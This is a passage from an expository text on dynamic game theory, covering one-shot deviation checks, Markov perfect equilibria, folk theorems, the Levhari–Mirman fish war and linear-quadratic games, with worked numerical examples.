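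*Variance strikes back* (2025) points out that when several people have such preferences, each plays against their own future selves as well as against the others. *Repeated games with present-biased preferences* (Chade, Prokopovych and Smith, 2008) studies this in infinitely repeated games, where payoffs have weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. In one example, β = 1/3, δ = 6/7 and player 2's strategy is to defect in period 2. Compared with cooperating, defecting gains 1 in period 2, loses 2 in period 3 and makes no difference afterwards. In period 2, player 2 values this at 1 − 2 × 2/7 = 3/7 and defects. In period 1, both amounts lie in the future, so β applies equally to both, and defecting looks worse than cooperating because 1 − 2 × 6/7 is negative. Player 2 would therefore prefer, in period 1, to plan to cooperate in period 2, although the profile passes every one-shot check.

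Chade and colleagues show that the principle holds again if we check every one-shot deviation twice, once with the present bias and once with β = 1. People apply the bias to a change they make today, but not when comparing payoffs at two later dates, so the two tests cover every step of the proof. "Never invest" fails the second test, because without the bias finishing the project is worth −3 + 5 = 2.

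In their repeated games, players can always support the same path of play with strategies that pass both tests, by threatening any player who deviates with that player's worst equilibrium. Markov strategies usually don't allow this, because play after a deviation depends only on the resulting state.

### Forgotten moves

Suppose a player chooses L or R twice and can't remember the first choice when making the second. LL gives a payoff of 1, RR gives 2, and a mismatch gives 0. The plan LL passes both one-shot checks because changing either move alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. However, changing both moves raises it to 2.

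If the player could remember the first move, the one-period check would find the problem. The strategy would then specify a second move after R, where L yields 0 and R yields 2. Planning L there would fail the check, and once the player planned R there, choosing L first would fail too. Without memory, the player must make the same second move after L and after R, so we can't test the second move separately for each first move.

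Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, discuss treating such a player as several selves, each responsible for one decision. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls a plan a multiselves equilibrium if it is best at each decision, given the player's other decisions. The paper uses a game like this one to show that such an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan, because LL still passes if we replace the payoff of 2 with any larger number. A randomised plan that passes can do even worse than LL. If the player chooses R with probability 1/3 each time, both actions give an expected payoff of 2/3 at each decision, so neither is a profitable deviation.

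The best plan always passes the one-period deviation check, but it can be hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) therefore studies equilibria of this kind as an alternative.

A more extreme case is a player who can't tell whether they are making the first choice or the second. The result of the check then depends on what counts as a deviation. Suppose a player who plans L gets a payoff of 1. If deviating means switching to R just once, the payoff falls to 0. If it means choosing R both times, because the two situations look identical, the payoff rises to 2. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes the choice between these interpretations as controversial.

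Streufert's method of dividing a game into pieces avoids the problem. Because the player doesn't remember the first move, no new subgame begins after it. Both choices therefore belong to the same piece, and the player can change them together in the check. In the model used here, everyone observes all past actions, so players forget nothing. But a modeller can create the same problem by leaving a player's own earlier move out of the state when it still affects payoffs. When players remember their own moves but can't see everyone else's, the check also requires specifying what they believe.

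### Deviations by groups

If two different players make these choices at the same time, and both receive the payoff, LL is a Nash equilibrium. Each would get 0 by switching alone, but both payoffs would double if they switched together. This is consistent with the one-shot deviation principle, because subgame perfection only rules out gains by one player at a time. In period 2 of the shared-stock game, the check is passed both when the two players take, which gives them 2 each, and when they both restrain, which gives them 4.8 each.

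We could extend the check to groups by asking whether any group can change its members' actions in one period so that they all gain. This works if the members always have the same payoffs, because we can treat the group as a single player. Otherwise, checking one period at a time may not be enough. Suppose two players can make a joint change in period 1 that raises player 1's payoff by 3 and lowers player 2's by 1, and another in period 2 that lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and raises player 2's by 3. Each change alone hurts one player, but without discounting, the two together raise each player's payoff by 2. Undoing the last change would help player 1 and hurt player 2, so the single-player argument doesn't apply.

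## Choosing among several equilibria

With δ = 0.9, period 2 of the shared-stock game has three equilibria when the stock is intact. Both players can restrain, for 4.8 each, or both can take, for 2 each. They can also both restrain with probability 5/9, since, as shown earlier, that probability makes the other player indifferent between the two actions. Each player's expected payoff is then 2 + 2 × 5/9, or about 3.11.

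To continue backward induction to period 1, we can choose any of these three values. If we call the chosen value v, each player gets 3 + 0.9v when both restrain in period 1, and the other payoffs don't depend on v. Period 1 again has three equilibria, and in the randomised one each player restrains with probability 1/(0.9v). The table shows each combination's value to a player at the start of the game.

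| Equilibrium chosen for period 2 | Value in period 2 | Both restrain in period 1 | Both take in period 1 | Both randomise in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4.8 | 7.32 | 2 | 2.46 (restraining with probability 0.23) |
| Both restrain with probability 5/9 | 3.11 | 5.8 | 2 | 2.71 (probability 0.36) |
| Both take | 2 | 4.8 | 2 | 3.11 (probability 0.56) |

The game therefore has nine Markov perfect equilibria. Three of them have both players taking in period 1. These three lead to the same play, because the stock is then gone, and differ only in what the players would have done with an intact stock in period 2. In the last column, the players' payoffs fall as an intact stock becomes more valuable. A player who randomises is indifferent, so their payoff equals what they would get by taking, which is 2 + 2p if the other player restrains with probability p. When an intact stock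 is worth more, a smaller p is enough to make restraint as good as taking, so this payoff is lower.

The choice of equilibrium also matters for any decision before period 1. If player 1 could sell their share of the fishery for 4 before the game began, they would keep it under three of the nine equilibria and sell it under the other six.

An intact stock is worth at least 2 in every period, so each period except the last has three equilibria whatever the players do later. A game with T periods therefore has 3^(T−1) Markov perfect equilibria, which is more than a billion when T = 20. The Markov restriction doesn't reduce this number, because the stock is intact at a given date only if both players have always restrained. Only one history leads to that state, so every subgame perfect equilibrium is Markov.

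### When the solution is unique

If every one-stage game has exactly one equilibrium, backward induction finds only one equilibrium of the whole game. That equilibrium is also the only subgame perfect one, even among strategies that depend on the whole history, because after any history the players must play the one-stage game's only equilibrium. The shared-stock game has this property when δ is below 1/2, since taking is then the better choice whatever the other player does. So does any game in which players move one at a time and no player is ever indifferent between two actions.

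In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium values are unique even when the strategies are not. Suppose a one-stage game has two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), which give player 1 payoffs of v and v′. Player 1 can't gain by switching from x to x′ against y, so (x′, y) gives player 1 at most v. Player 2 can't lower player 1's payoff by switching from y′ to y against x′, so (x′, y) gives player 1 at least v′. Hence v ≥ v′. Exchanging the two equilibria in this argument gives v′ ≥ v, so v = v′. Every selection therefore produces the same values in the last period, and so the same one-stage games in the period before.

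By the same argument, neither player can gain by deviating from (x′, y), so players can take their strategies from different equilibria. This does not hold in the shared-stock game, where a player who follows one equilibrium and restrains gets only 1 if the other player follows another equilibrium and takes.

Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, studies a contest in which thinking runs down the clock of the player whose turn it is but helps both players prepare. Suppose player 1 has an attack worth 1 that is ready after two periods of thought, and the opponent can defend against it only if player 1 thinks for four. Attacking after two periods and attacking after three are both optimal. In the zero-sum version, the starting position is worth 1 to player 1 either way.

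### Ties when players move one at a time

When only one player moves at a time and no one randomises, multiple equilibria can arise only from ties. A player who is indifferent between two actions may choose either, and the choice can change what earlier players want to do. Seven gives a recursion that finds every outcome these equilibria can produce without trying every way of breaking the ties.

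Let E(h) be the set of final outcomes that some pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibrium produces from history h onward. If the game is over at h, E(h) contains only the outcome reached. Otherwise, let i be the player who moves at h, and write ha for h followed by action a.

1. For each action a, find the lowest payoff to player i among the outcomes in E(ha).
2. Let β be the highest of these lowest payoffs.
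3. Put into E(h) every outcome in any E(ha) that gives player i at least β.

This works because an equilibrium can break later ties differently after each action. To support an outcome that begins with action a, we assume that every other action would lead to the equilibrium continuation that is worst for player i. If player i still prefers a, the outcome belongs in the set. An outcome that gives player i less than β fails this test, because some other action gives player i more in every equilibrium that could follow it.

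One of Seven's examples has three decisions. Player 2 can stop at once for a payoff of 2. If player 2 continues, player 1 can stop, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1. If player 1 also continues, player 2 chooses between two endings. Both give player 2 a payoff of 3, but player 1 gets 0 in one and 3 in the other.

Player 2 is indifferent at the last decision, so both endings stay in the set. At the middle decision, player 1 gets 2 by stopping and as little as 0 by continuing, so β = 2. This keeps the outcome where player 1 stops and the ending that gives each player 3, but removes the ending that gives player 1 nothing. At the first decision, player 2 gets 2 by stopping and as little as 1 by continuing, so β = 2. The remaining outcomes are player 2 stopping immediately and the ending that gives each player 3.

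Every action in this game occurs in some equilibrium, but not every path does. Player 2 continues at the start in one equilibrium, and player 1 plans to stop in another. If we combined the two, player 2 would get 1 by continuing when they could have had 2. We therefore need to keep track of whole outcomes, because a list of acceptable actions at each decision doesn't show which actions occur together in an equilibrium.

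Seven also proposes rules for choosing among the solutions. Under one rule, each player picks the action with the highest worst-case payoff, counting only later actions that the same rule allows. This rule always selects from the backward-induction solutions. In the example, player 1 would stop to avoid the risk of getting 0, so player 2 stops at once and gets 2, although both players would get 3 if they continued to the right ending. Under a more pessimistic rule, players guard against every path made up of equilibrium actions, including paths that no single equilibrium produces. This rule can select an action that is not in any backward-induction solution.

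The recursion treats every history separately, so to obtain a Markov perfect equilibrium, we must break each tie the same way after all histories that lead to the same state.

### Equilibria without randomisation

When players move at the same time, a one-stage game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies at all, as in rock–paper–scissors. Watanabe and Yamashita (2017), in *Existence of a Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Markov Games with Strategic Complementarities*, give conditions that rule this out when actions, states and the horizon are all finite. Actions and states are whole numbers, or lists of whole numbers, so we can rank them from low to high. The payoffs must satisfy four conditions:

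- If an action has several parts, such as a price and an investment, raising one part never makes it less attractive to raise another.
- Raising one's own action becomes no less attractive when the other players raise theirs.
- Raising one's own action becomes no less attractive when the state is higher.
- A player's payoff doesn't fall when the state or the other players' actions rise.

The same four conditions on payoffs must also hold for the probability that the next state lies in any given set of high states. A set of high states is one that, whenever it contains a state, also contains every state above it.

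The proof works backward. If next period's values rise with the state, the second and third conditions carry over from current payoffs and transition probabilities to the one-stage game. That game then has a greatest equilibrium, in which every player's action is at least as high as in any other equilibrium, and these actions rise with the state. The fourth condition ensures that this period's values also rise with the state, so the same argument applies to the period before. Without the fourth condition, values might fall as the state rose. Higher actions today would then lead to worse states tomorrow, which could reverse the complementarity between the players' actions, so complementarity in each period's payoffs alone doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium.

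We can find the greatest equilibrium by starting with everyone's highest action and repeatedly replacing each action with the player's highest best reply. Complementarity ensures that the actions never go up, so with finitely many actions the process must stop. The actions also can't fall below those in any equilibrium, so the process stops at the greatest one.

The shared-stock game fits these conditions if we rank restraining above taking and an intact stock above a lost one. To keep the available actions the same in both states, we can let players "restrain" after the stock is gone, but nobody would because it lowers their payoff by 1. Choosing the greatest equilibrium in every period then gives restraint in periods 1 and 2 and taking in period 3. This is the equilibrium found earlier, and it gives each player 7.32, the highest payoff either gets in any of the nine equilibria.

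In any one-stage game that meets the conditions, no player prefers another equilibrium to the greatest one, because each player benefits when the others choose higher actions. But over several periods, always choosing the greatest equilibrium can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that in the last period a good state is worth 10 to each of two players, and a bad state has one equilibrium worth 9 to each and another worth 2. In the period before, each player can contribute, which lowers their own payoff by 3, raises the other's by 5, and raises the probability of the good state by one half. If neither contributes, the bad state is certain. There is no discounting.

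| Equilibrium chosen in the bad state | Gain to a player from raising the probability | Do they contribute? | Total payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 9 | ½ × (10 − 9) = 0.5 | No | 9 |
| Worth 2 | ½ × (10 − 2) = 4 | Yes | −3 + 5 + 10 = 12 |

The players expect a poor outcome in the bad state, which gives them a reason to avoid that state. This expectation works as a threat even though the strategies are Markov, because the players' earlier actions affect the state.

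Watanabe and Yamashita apply their theorem to firms that set prices and invest in making their products more appealing. Each firm's demand rises with its rivals' prices, so each has more reason to raise its price when its rivals raise theirs. If investment also raises the chances of high future appeal in a suitable way, there is a pure Markov perfect equilibrium in which prices and investment both rise with the products' appeal. Watanabe and Yamashita's conditions allow several equilibria, unlike earlier conditions for such games by Curtat and Amir, which also forced the equilibrium to be unique.

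### What the Markov restriction removes

In a repeated game, past play does not affect later payoffs, so the Markov restriction can exclude many equilibria. Suppose two players play the following game twice.

| | C | D | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| N | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The one-shot game has two pure equilibria, D/D and N/N, and a mixed one in which each player chooses D with probability 3/4 and N with probability 1/4 and gets 0.75 on average. C/C is not an equilibrium because either player could get 5 instead of 4 by switching to D. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the players use one of the three equilibria in each period, so the most each can get is 3 + 3δ.

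Now let the players choose C in period 1, then N in period 2 if both chose C and D otherwise. Period 2 is an equilibrium in either case. In period 1, following the plan gives 4 + 3δ and switching to D gives 5 + δ, so nobody gains by switching if

4 + 3δ ≥ 5 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

The profile is then subgame perfect, and it gives each player 1 more than the best Markov perfect equilibrium. If the players punish a deviation more harshly, with the randomised equilibrium, the possible loss rises from 2 to 2.25, so the threshold falls to 4/9.

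To find equilibria like this by backward induction, we have to keep every equilibrium value in each state and let the choice among them depend on the history. The number of combinations grows quickly, and enumerating them requires specialised algorithms.

With a longer horizon, the restriction removes far more. If the players repeat this game 20 times without discounting, they can choose C until the last period and N in the last, and switch to D permanently if anyone deviates. A player who deviates gains 1 and later loses at least 2. Each player averages 79/20 = 3.95 per period, compared with at most 3 in a Markov perfect equilibrium.

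Benoit and Krishna (1985) prove a general result of this kind, known as a folk theorem, in *Finitely Repeated Games*. Under weak conditions, a long enough repeated game has subgame perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come as close as we like to any combination that is feasible and individually rational. A combination is individually rational if each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold them down to. In our game, average payoffs can be close to 4 for both players, close to 1 for both, or close to 4.5 for one and 2 for the other. Subgame perfection alone therefore predicts very little in such a game.

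The theorem depends on having more than one equilibrium to choose from at the end. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, explain the proof by splitting the game into a long main part and a short final phase. If every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-period game, players can use the final phase to reward those who followed the plan and punish those who did not. A long enough final phase makes the punishment outweigh any gain from deviating shortly before it. Its length can then stay fixed as the main part grows, so it has almost no effect on average payoffs. If a player deviates earlier in the main part, the others have time to hold the deviator to a low payoff for a while and then move to a path that leaves the deviator worse off than before. That path also gives the players who carried out the punishment more than they would get if they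 had refused.

If we remove N from the table, D/D becomes the only equilibrium, and the players choose D in every period however long the game lasts, for the same reason as in the chain-store paradox. Smith showed that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs from the start. Once a threat deters player 1 from deviating, the final phase can include action profiles in which player 1 isn't playing a best reply, and these may give two different payoffs to player 2. The construction then continues with player 3.

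### The case for ignoring the past

Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction partly for its simplicity. A player who chooses N after C/C and D otherwise does so only because the other player does the same. Maskin and Tirole call this "bootstrapping", and regard Markov strategies as the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality. They also argue that bygones should be bygones. Whatever the players did in period 1, they face the same game afterwards, so they should play it the same way. This has some intuitive force in the twice-played game, because after a deviation the players are supposed to choose D and get 1 each, when both choosing N would give them 3 each.

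Their third argument is that "minor causes should have minor effects", so events that hardly matter to future payoffs should hardly influence behaviour. The definition of a Markov strategy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that in period 2, N/N pays 3.001 instead of 3 if both players chose C in period 1. The state must now record whether they did, so the strategy of punishing deviations becomes Markov. Maskin and Tirole would still reject it, because they argue that we should consider only equilibria close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the game without the extra 0.001.

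Even this approach fails in some games with ties. The following payoffs reproduce a counterexample that Maskin and Tirole describe. Player 1 chooses U or D, then player 2 sees the choice and picks L or R.

| | Player 2 picks L | Player 2 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff after U | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1's payoff after D | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If player 2 is indifferent between L and R, a Markov strategy must use the same probabilities after U and D. Player 1 then gets 0.5 more from D and chooses it. But if player 2 slightly prefers L after U and R after D, player 1 gets 1 from U and 0.5 from D, and so chooses U. An arbitrarily small change in player 2's payoffs can therefore reverse player 1's choice. Maskin and Tirole reply that such cases are exceptional because they require an exact tie.

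### What players learn from each other

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, objects that the restriction makes people's beliefs implausibly passive. In his example, which Maskin and Tirole quote, player 1's bargaining strategy is to always demand half of the surplus. Suppose player 1 instead demands 60 percent in each of the first 17 rounds. If strategies can't depend on the past, player 2 must still expect a demand for half in round 18. Someone who thought player 1 was following a simple rule would expect another demand for 60 percent. Rubinstein argues that people normally learn from experience, so assuming they don't defeats much of the purpose of modeling repeated interaction.

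Maskin and Tirole sympathise with this view but answer that the example describes a game in which players don't know each other's preferences, and that the model should include this uncertainty. The state then contains player 2's beliefs about player 1's preferences, which change as player 1 makes demands. This reply is convincing when players have something to learn about each other. When everyone's preferences are known, the problem remains, but it isn't specific to Markov strategies. In any subgame perfect equilibrium, players expect the others to return to their strategies after a deviation, however many deviations they have already seen.

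Seven shows that letting players learn from moves when preferences are already known can require strategies that fail the one-shot check. In a "historical equilibrium", players choose whole plans that link their actions at different dates, so an observed move changes what others expect next. In one example with three decisions, player 1 can stop at once for a payoff of 2. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop, which gives player 1 nothing and player 2 a payoff of 3. If player 2 also continues, player 1 can stop, for payoffs of 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or continue, for payoffs of 3 and 5. Backward induction leads player 1 to stop at once. In one historical equilibrium, player 1 continues, player 2 continues with probability 16/21, and player 1 then continues with probability one half. Player 1's expected payoff is 8/3, which is more than the 2 from stopping at once. But player 1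 gives up 1 by continuing at the last decision, so these strategies fail the check.

### A foundation in small payoff differences

Maskin and Tirole's arguments are about which behaviour is reasonable to assume. Bhaskar and colleagues instead derive Markov behaviour from other assumptions. They assume that only one player moves at a time, that all players except possibly one have limited memory, and that each player's payoffs include small random amounts that nobody else sees. They call an equilibrium purifiable if the game with these private amounts has equilibria that approach it as the amounts shrink to zero. In the games they study, every purifiable equilibrium is Markov.

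The random private amounts in the payoffs break ties, so a player almost always has a single best action. That player would respond to a past event that no longer affects payoffs only if the event changed what someone will do later. The later player would in turn respond only if a still later player did, and so on. If memory is limited, there eventually comes a player who can't remember the event and so can't respond to it, which means no earlier player has a reason to respond either.

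In the entry game described earlier, indifferent challengers threaten to enter if the incumbent accommodated entry in the previous period. This threat disappears when payoffs are private. No future challenger remembers what happened before the current period, so the incumbent ignores it when deciding whether to fight. Each challenger then faces the same chance of a fight whatever happened in the previous period, and decides whether to enter based on its private payoff. Without the threat, the incumbent accommodates entry in every period.

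An equilibrium in mixed strategies can still be purifiable. In *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012) prove that with finitely many players and states, every Markov perfect equilibrium that doesn't depend on the date is purifiable. They also show that when players with limited memory repeat a game that has several backward-induction solutions, in every purifiable equilibrium they use one of these solutions in each period, and the choice doesn't depend on what happened before.

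A game with a last period has only finitely many periods to remember, so memory is automatically limited. The argument therefore gives good grounds for the Markov restriction in finite games where players move one at a time. In those games, the restriction matters only when there are ties.

The argument doesn't extend to simultaneous moves. In period 2 of the twice-played game, N is strictly the best choice if the other player chooses N, and D is strictly the best if the other chooses D, even with small private payoffs. Each player therefore has a reason to respond to what happened in period 1 when the other does so at the same time, without needing a later player to respond to it too. The plan of playing C and punishing deviations therefore survives whenever δ > 1/2.

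For games with simultaneous moves, then, the restriction to Markov strategies is an assumption about behavior that can be wrong. Maskin and Tirole point out that researchers can test it with data or experiments. If past actions still help to predict what players do once we account for the state, either the players aren't using Markov strategies or the state leaves out something that matters to them.

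## Games with continuous states and actions

When stocks, catches or prices can take any value in an interval, each date has infinitely many one-stage games, and we can't solve them one at a time as in the shared-stock game. The usual method is to look for a formula that solves them all together:

1. Guess the form of the value function, such as "a constant times log x, plus another constant", and leave the constants open.
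2. Assume that next period's values have this form, and solve this period's one-stage game for an arbitrary state x.
3. Substitute the solution into the payoffs and check that this period's values have the same form. Matching the constants gives a recursion for them.
4. Check that each player's action is a best reply among all available actions, including those far from the proposed one.

The last period determines the final constants, and the recursion gives the earlier ones. The one-shot deviation principle doesn't require finite action sets, so a profile that passes the last check at every date and state is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

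### A fishery with three periods

The standard example is the fishing game in Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980). Two players fish from a stock x and catch c_1 and c_2. The fish they leave grow into next period's stock, (x − c_1 − c_2)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Each player's payoff in a period is the logarithm of their catch.

In the last period, both players want the whole stock, so the model needs a rule for dividing it. Fesselmeyer, Mirman and Santugini (2013), in *Strategic Interactions in a One-Sector Growth Model*, assume an equal split. They note that the division doesn't affect earlier play, because log(x/2) = log x − log 2 and a different share would only change the constant.

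The guess is V_t(x) = A_t log x + B_t for each player. The equal split gives A_T = 1 and B_T = −log 2. In any earlier period, player i chooses c_i to maximise

log c_i + αδA_t+1 log(x − c_1 − c_2) + δB_t+1.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

1/c_i = αδA_t+1 / (x − c_1 − c_2).

The right-hand side is the same for both players, so their catches are equal. Writing c_t for the common catch, we get x − 2c_t = αδA_t+1 c_t, and therefore

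c_t = x/(2 + αδA_t+1).

Both the catch and the fish left behind are fixed fractions of x. When we substitute them into the payoff, log x appears once from the catch and αδA_t+1 times from the remaining stock. Everything else is constant, so the guess is correct, with

A_t = 1 + αδA_t+1.

The strategies don't depend on B_t, but we need it to calculate payoffs. For α = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and T = 3, the recursion gives the numbers below. The last three columns show the outcome if the players maximised the sum of their payoffs, and compare the stocks in the two cases, both starting from x = 1.

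| Period | A_t | Share each player takes | Share each takes under joint management | Stock in equilibrium | Stock under joint management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6525 | 0.377 | 0.303 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.496 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.302 | 0.442 |

Under joint management, the players count the value of a fish left in the water to both of them, so αδA_t+1 doubles in the first-order condition and each catch is x/(2 + 2αδA_t+1). The players catch less in period 1 and more in periods 2 and 3. Each player's total payoff rises from −3.94 to −3.80, the same gain as from catching 5.7 percent more fish in every period.

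As the horizon grows, each player's share in the first period falls toward (1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ), or 0.355 with these numbers. If both players keep taking this share, the stock eventually settles at 0.29. Under joint management, each player takes 0.275 of the stock, which settles at 0.45. Levhari and Mirman found the infinite-horizon solution by working backward and taking the limit. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, obtain the same share by applying guess-and-verify directly to the infinite-horizon game. Nowak (2006), in *A note on an equilibrium in the great fish war game*, proves that the finite-horizon strategies converge to an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game.

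Amir and Nannerup also show that the overfishing disappears if both players commit at the start to a fixed list of catches. With Markov strategies, a player who leaves extra fish knows that the other will take part of the resulting stock next period (40.8 percent of it in period 2 of the example). If the other player's catches are fixed in advance, this loss doesn't occur, and the equilibrium is the same as joint management. Amir and Nannerup call this equilibrium subgame perfect because the players would make the same plan again at any later point on its path. However, it doesn't meet the definition used here, which also covers histories off the path, because the planned catches are too large for the remaining stock after someone has overfished.

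### Checking for a global best reply

In the fishery, with the other player's catch fixed, player i's payoff is a sum of two logarithms and is strictly concave in c_i. It falls to minus infinity as c_i approaches zero or the whole remaining stock. The first-order condition therefore has one solution, which is the global maximum.

The first-order condition can pick out an action that isn't a best reply when a small change in the state makes another player behave differently. Suppose a firm that invests k gets k − k²/2, and that its rival leaves the market next period if k is at least 2, which is worth an extra 1 to the firm. The first-order condition gives k = 1, where the second derivative is negative and the payoff is 0.5. But k = 2 gives 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so k = 1 isn't a best reply, even though no small change from it is profitable. Fesselmeyer and colleagues warn that value functions in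 dynamic games may not be concave, although they are concave in the fishery.

Guess-and-verify also doesn't show that the equilibrium is unique. Suppose both players claim the whole stock in period 1, and the rules divide it between them when claims exceed the supply. Neither player alone can leave any stock for period 2, so both get a total payoff of minus infinity whatever either one does. These claims are therefore an equilibrium, though an odd one. Amir and Nannerup exclude it by considering only strategies whose combined catch never exceeds the stock.

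Fesselmeyer and colleagues extend the fishery model without losing the logarithmic form. They let the growth exponent vary at random, and only its mean affects the strategies. They also let players invest part of their catch in future growth. When only total investment matters, there is a continuum of equilibria that differ in how the investment is divided between the players. Consumption and the future stock are the same in all of them, so the choice of equilibrium doesn't change the continuation values, as it does in the shared-stock game.

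### Linear-quadratic games

A second common guess is a quadratic value function. It works when the next state is a linear function of the current state and actions, and each player's costs are quadratic.

Suppose the state x can be any number, such as the distance of a vehicle from its target. Two players choose numbers u_1 and u_2, and the next state is fx + u_1 + u_2. In each period, player i incurs a loss of q_i x² + r_i u_i², with r_i > 0, and after the last period a further loss equal to a multiple of x². There is no discounting. Players minimise their losses, so the value function is the negative of the expected loss.

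Suppose player i's cost from period t + 1 on is p_i,t+1 x². In period t, player i minimises

r_i u_i² + p_i,t+1 (fx + u_1 + u_2)²,

which gives the first-order condition

r_i u_i = −p_i,t+1 (fx + u_1 + u_2).

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Their solution makes the next state k_t x, where

k_t = f/(1 + p_1,t+1/r_1 + p_2,t+1/r_2),

and player i's action is u_i = −(p_i,t+1/r_i) k_t x. Substituting this into the costs gives another quadratic function, with

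p_i,t = q_i + k_t² (p_i,t+1 + p_i,t+1²/r_i).

These are coupled Riccati recursions. Each player's recursion depends on the other's through k_t, so we have to run them together, whereas a single decision-maker has only one.

Two conditions need checking at every date. The curvature condition, r_i + p_i,t+1 > 0, ensures that the first-order condition gives a minimum. If r_i = 1 and p_i,t+1 = −2, the first-order condition instead gives the action with the highest cost, and the player can lower the cost without limit by choosing ever more extreme actions. The invertibility condition requires the equations to have exactly one solution, which here means that 1 + p_1,t+1/r_1 + p_2,t+1/r_2 isn't zero.

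The curvature condition alone doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. If r_i = 1 and p_i,t+1 = −1/2 for both players, each has a unique best reply, which is to choose fx more than the other player's action. No pair of actions satisfies both unless fx = 0. Negative values of p_i arise when players benefit from a state far from zero. When all the q_i and final costs are at least zero, both conditions hold in this one-dimensional game.

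If the state is a vector, the same steps apply with matrices. The next state is Fx + Σ_j B_j u_j, player i's cost from t + 1 on is x′P_i,t+1 x, and R_i takes the place of r_i. The first-order conditions become

(R_i + B_i′P_i,t+1 B_i) u_i + B_i′P_i,t+1 Σ_j≠i B_j u_j = −B_i′P_i,t+1 Fx.

The matrix multiplying u_i must be positive definite, and the matrix of all players' combined equations must be invertible. With several state variables, invertibility can fail even when all costs are positive, so a program should test it at each date. When both conditions hold at every date, each one-stage game has only one equilibrium, so the whole game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. The method extends to private information, but the calculation must then include players' beliefs.

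*Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) gives an example in which two players have three periods to move a state from 1 toward 0. The next state is x + u_1 + u_2, and each player i minimizes the sum of u_i² over the three periods plus the square of the final state. Working backward from p = 1, the coefficient on the squared final state, gives the ordinary equilibrium.

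| Period | Each player's action | Next state | Each player's cost from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.333x | 0.333x | 0.222x² |
| 2 | −0.154x | 0.692x | 0.130x² |
| 1 | −0.103x | 0.793x | 0.093x² |

If the players minimised their total cost, each would have a cost of 1/13, or about 0.077, instead of 0.093. In equilibrium they make too little effort because each ignores the benefit to the other.

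### Players who doubt each other's strategies

Velasevic and colleagues study players who worry that the others won't follow the equilibrium. Each player prepares for an imaginary adversary who replaces the other players' actions u with actions d. The adversary tries to raise the player's cost but incurs a penalty of μ(d − u)². A very large μ forces d to equal u, which gives the ordinary equilibrium. A smaller μ makes the player more cautious.

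The adversary adds another curvature condition. In the last period of the example, the coefficient on d² in the player's cost is 1 − μ, so μ must be greater than 1. Otherwise the adversary can raise the cost without limit, so the problem has no solution. If the curvature and invertibility conditions hold at every date, the strategies are again linear, and this robust equilibrium has a unique subgame perfect version.

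We can solve the last period by hand. With μ = 2 for both players, each chooses −0.4x instead of −0.333x and incurs a cost of 0.2x² instead of 0.222x². This choice happens to minimise their total cost. Velasevic and colleagues also find in simulations that total costs fall for some values of μ, even though everyone follows the proposed strategies. Preparing for someone else to do too little makes each player do more, which corrects part of the original problem.

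The robust profile isn't a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original game. If the other player chooses −0.4x, the best reply is −0.3x, which lowers the cost from 0.2x² to 0.18x². The profile is stable only if players evaluate their choices against the imaginary adversary.

Playing cautiously can also raise a player's cost when nothing goes badly wrong. In one experiment, Velasevic and colleagues added a random constant to player 2's action and compared an ordinary player 1 with a robust one using μ = 1.2. The 95th percentile of player 1's cost fell from 10.80 to 8.12, and the median fell from 1.35 to 1.26. The 5th percentile rose from 0.04 to 0.32 and the 25th from 0.32 to 0.52, although they describe the lower percentiles as almost unchanged. These increases are small in absolute terms, but a player who expects few disturbances might not want to accept them.

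### Two traders buying the same asset

A similar calculation shows how large traders should spread their orders over time. *Trade execution games in a Markovian environment* (Ohnishi and Shimoshimizu, 2024) models two traders who must each buy a fixed number of shares by the end of period T. Their orders push up the price, and part of this effect fades over time. The state contains seven numbers: each trader's wealth, each trader's remaining order, the market price, the remaining effect of past orders, and an outside influence such as small traders' orders.

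Each trader's payoff is −exp(−γW), where W is final wealth and γ measures risk aversion. A trader who hasn't completed the order by the end gets minus infinity, so each must buy all their remaining shares in period T. For earlier periods, the right guess for the value function is the negative exponential of a quadratic function of the state. Averaging over the normally distributed shocks preserves this form. Each trader's order is then a constant plus multiples of the two remaining orders, the remaining price effect and the outside influence. Wealth and the market price affect the values but not the strategies, as wealth did in the logarithmic consumption example.

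A two-period version without risk or outside influences shows what competition does. Suppose an order for q shares raises the current price by λq, and a fraction θ of that increase remains in the next period. A single trader who has to buy Q shares buys half in each period. With two traders who each have to buy Q, the first-order condition gives first-period orders of

Q(3 − θ)/(6 − 3θ).

The second derivative of each trader's payoff is −2λ(2 − θ), which is negative because θ is less than 1, so these orders are best replies. Ohnishi and Shimoshimizu's benchmark parameters give θ = 0.952, so each trader buys about 65 percent in the first period. Each buys early because the other's purchases will raise the price. In their ten-period simulations, two traders also buy faster than a single trader, and they buy even faster when the outside influence is more uncertain.

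### How a tie can break the backward step

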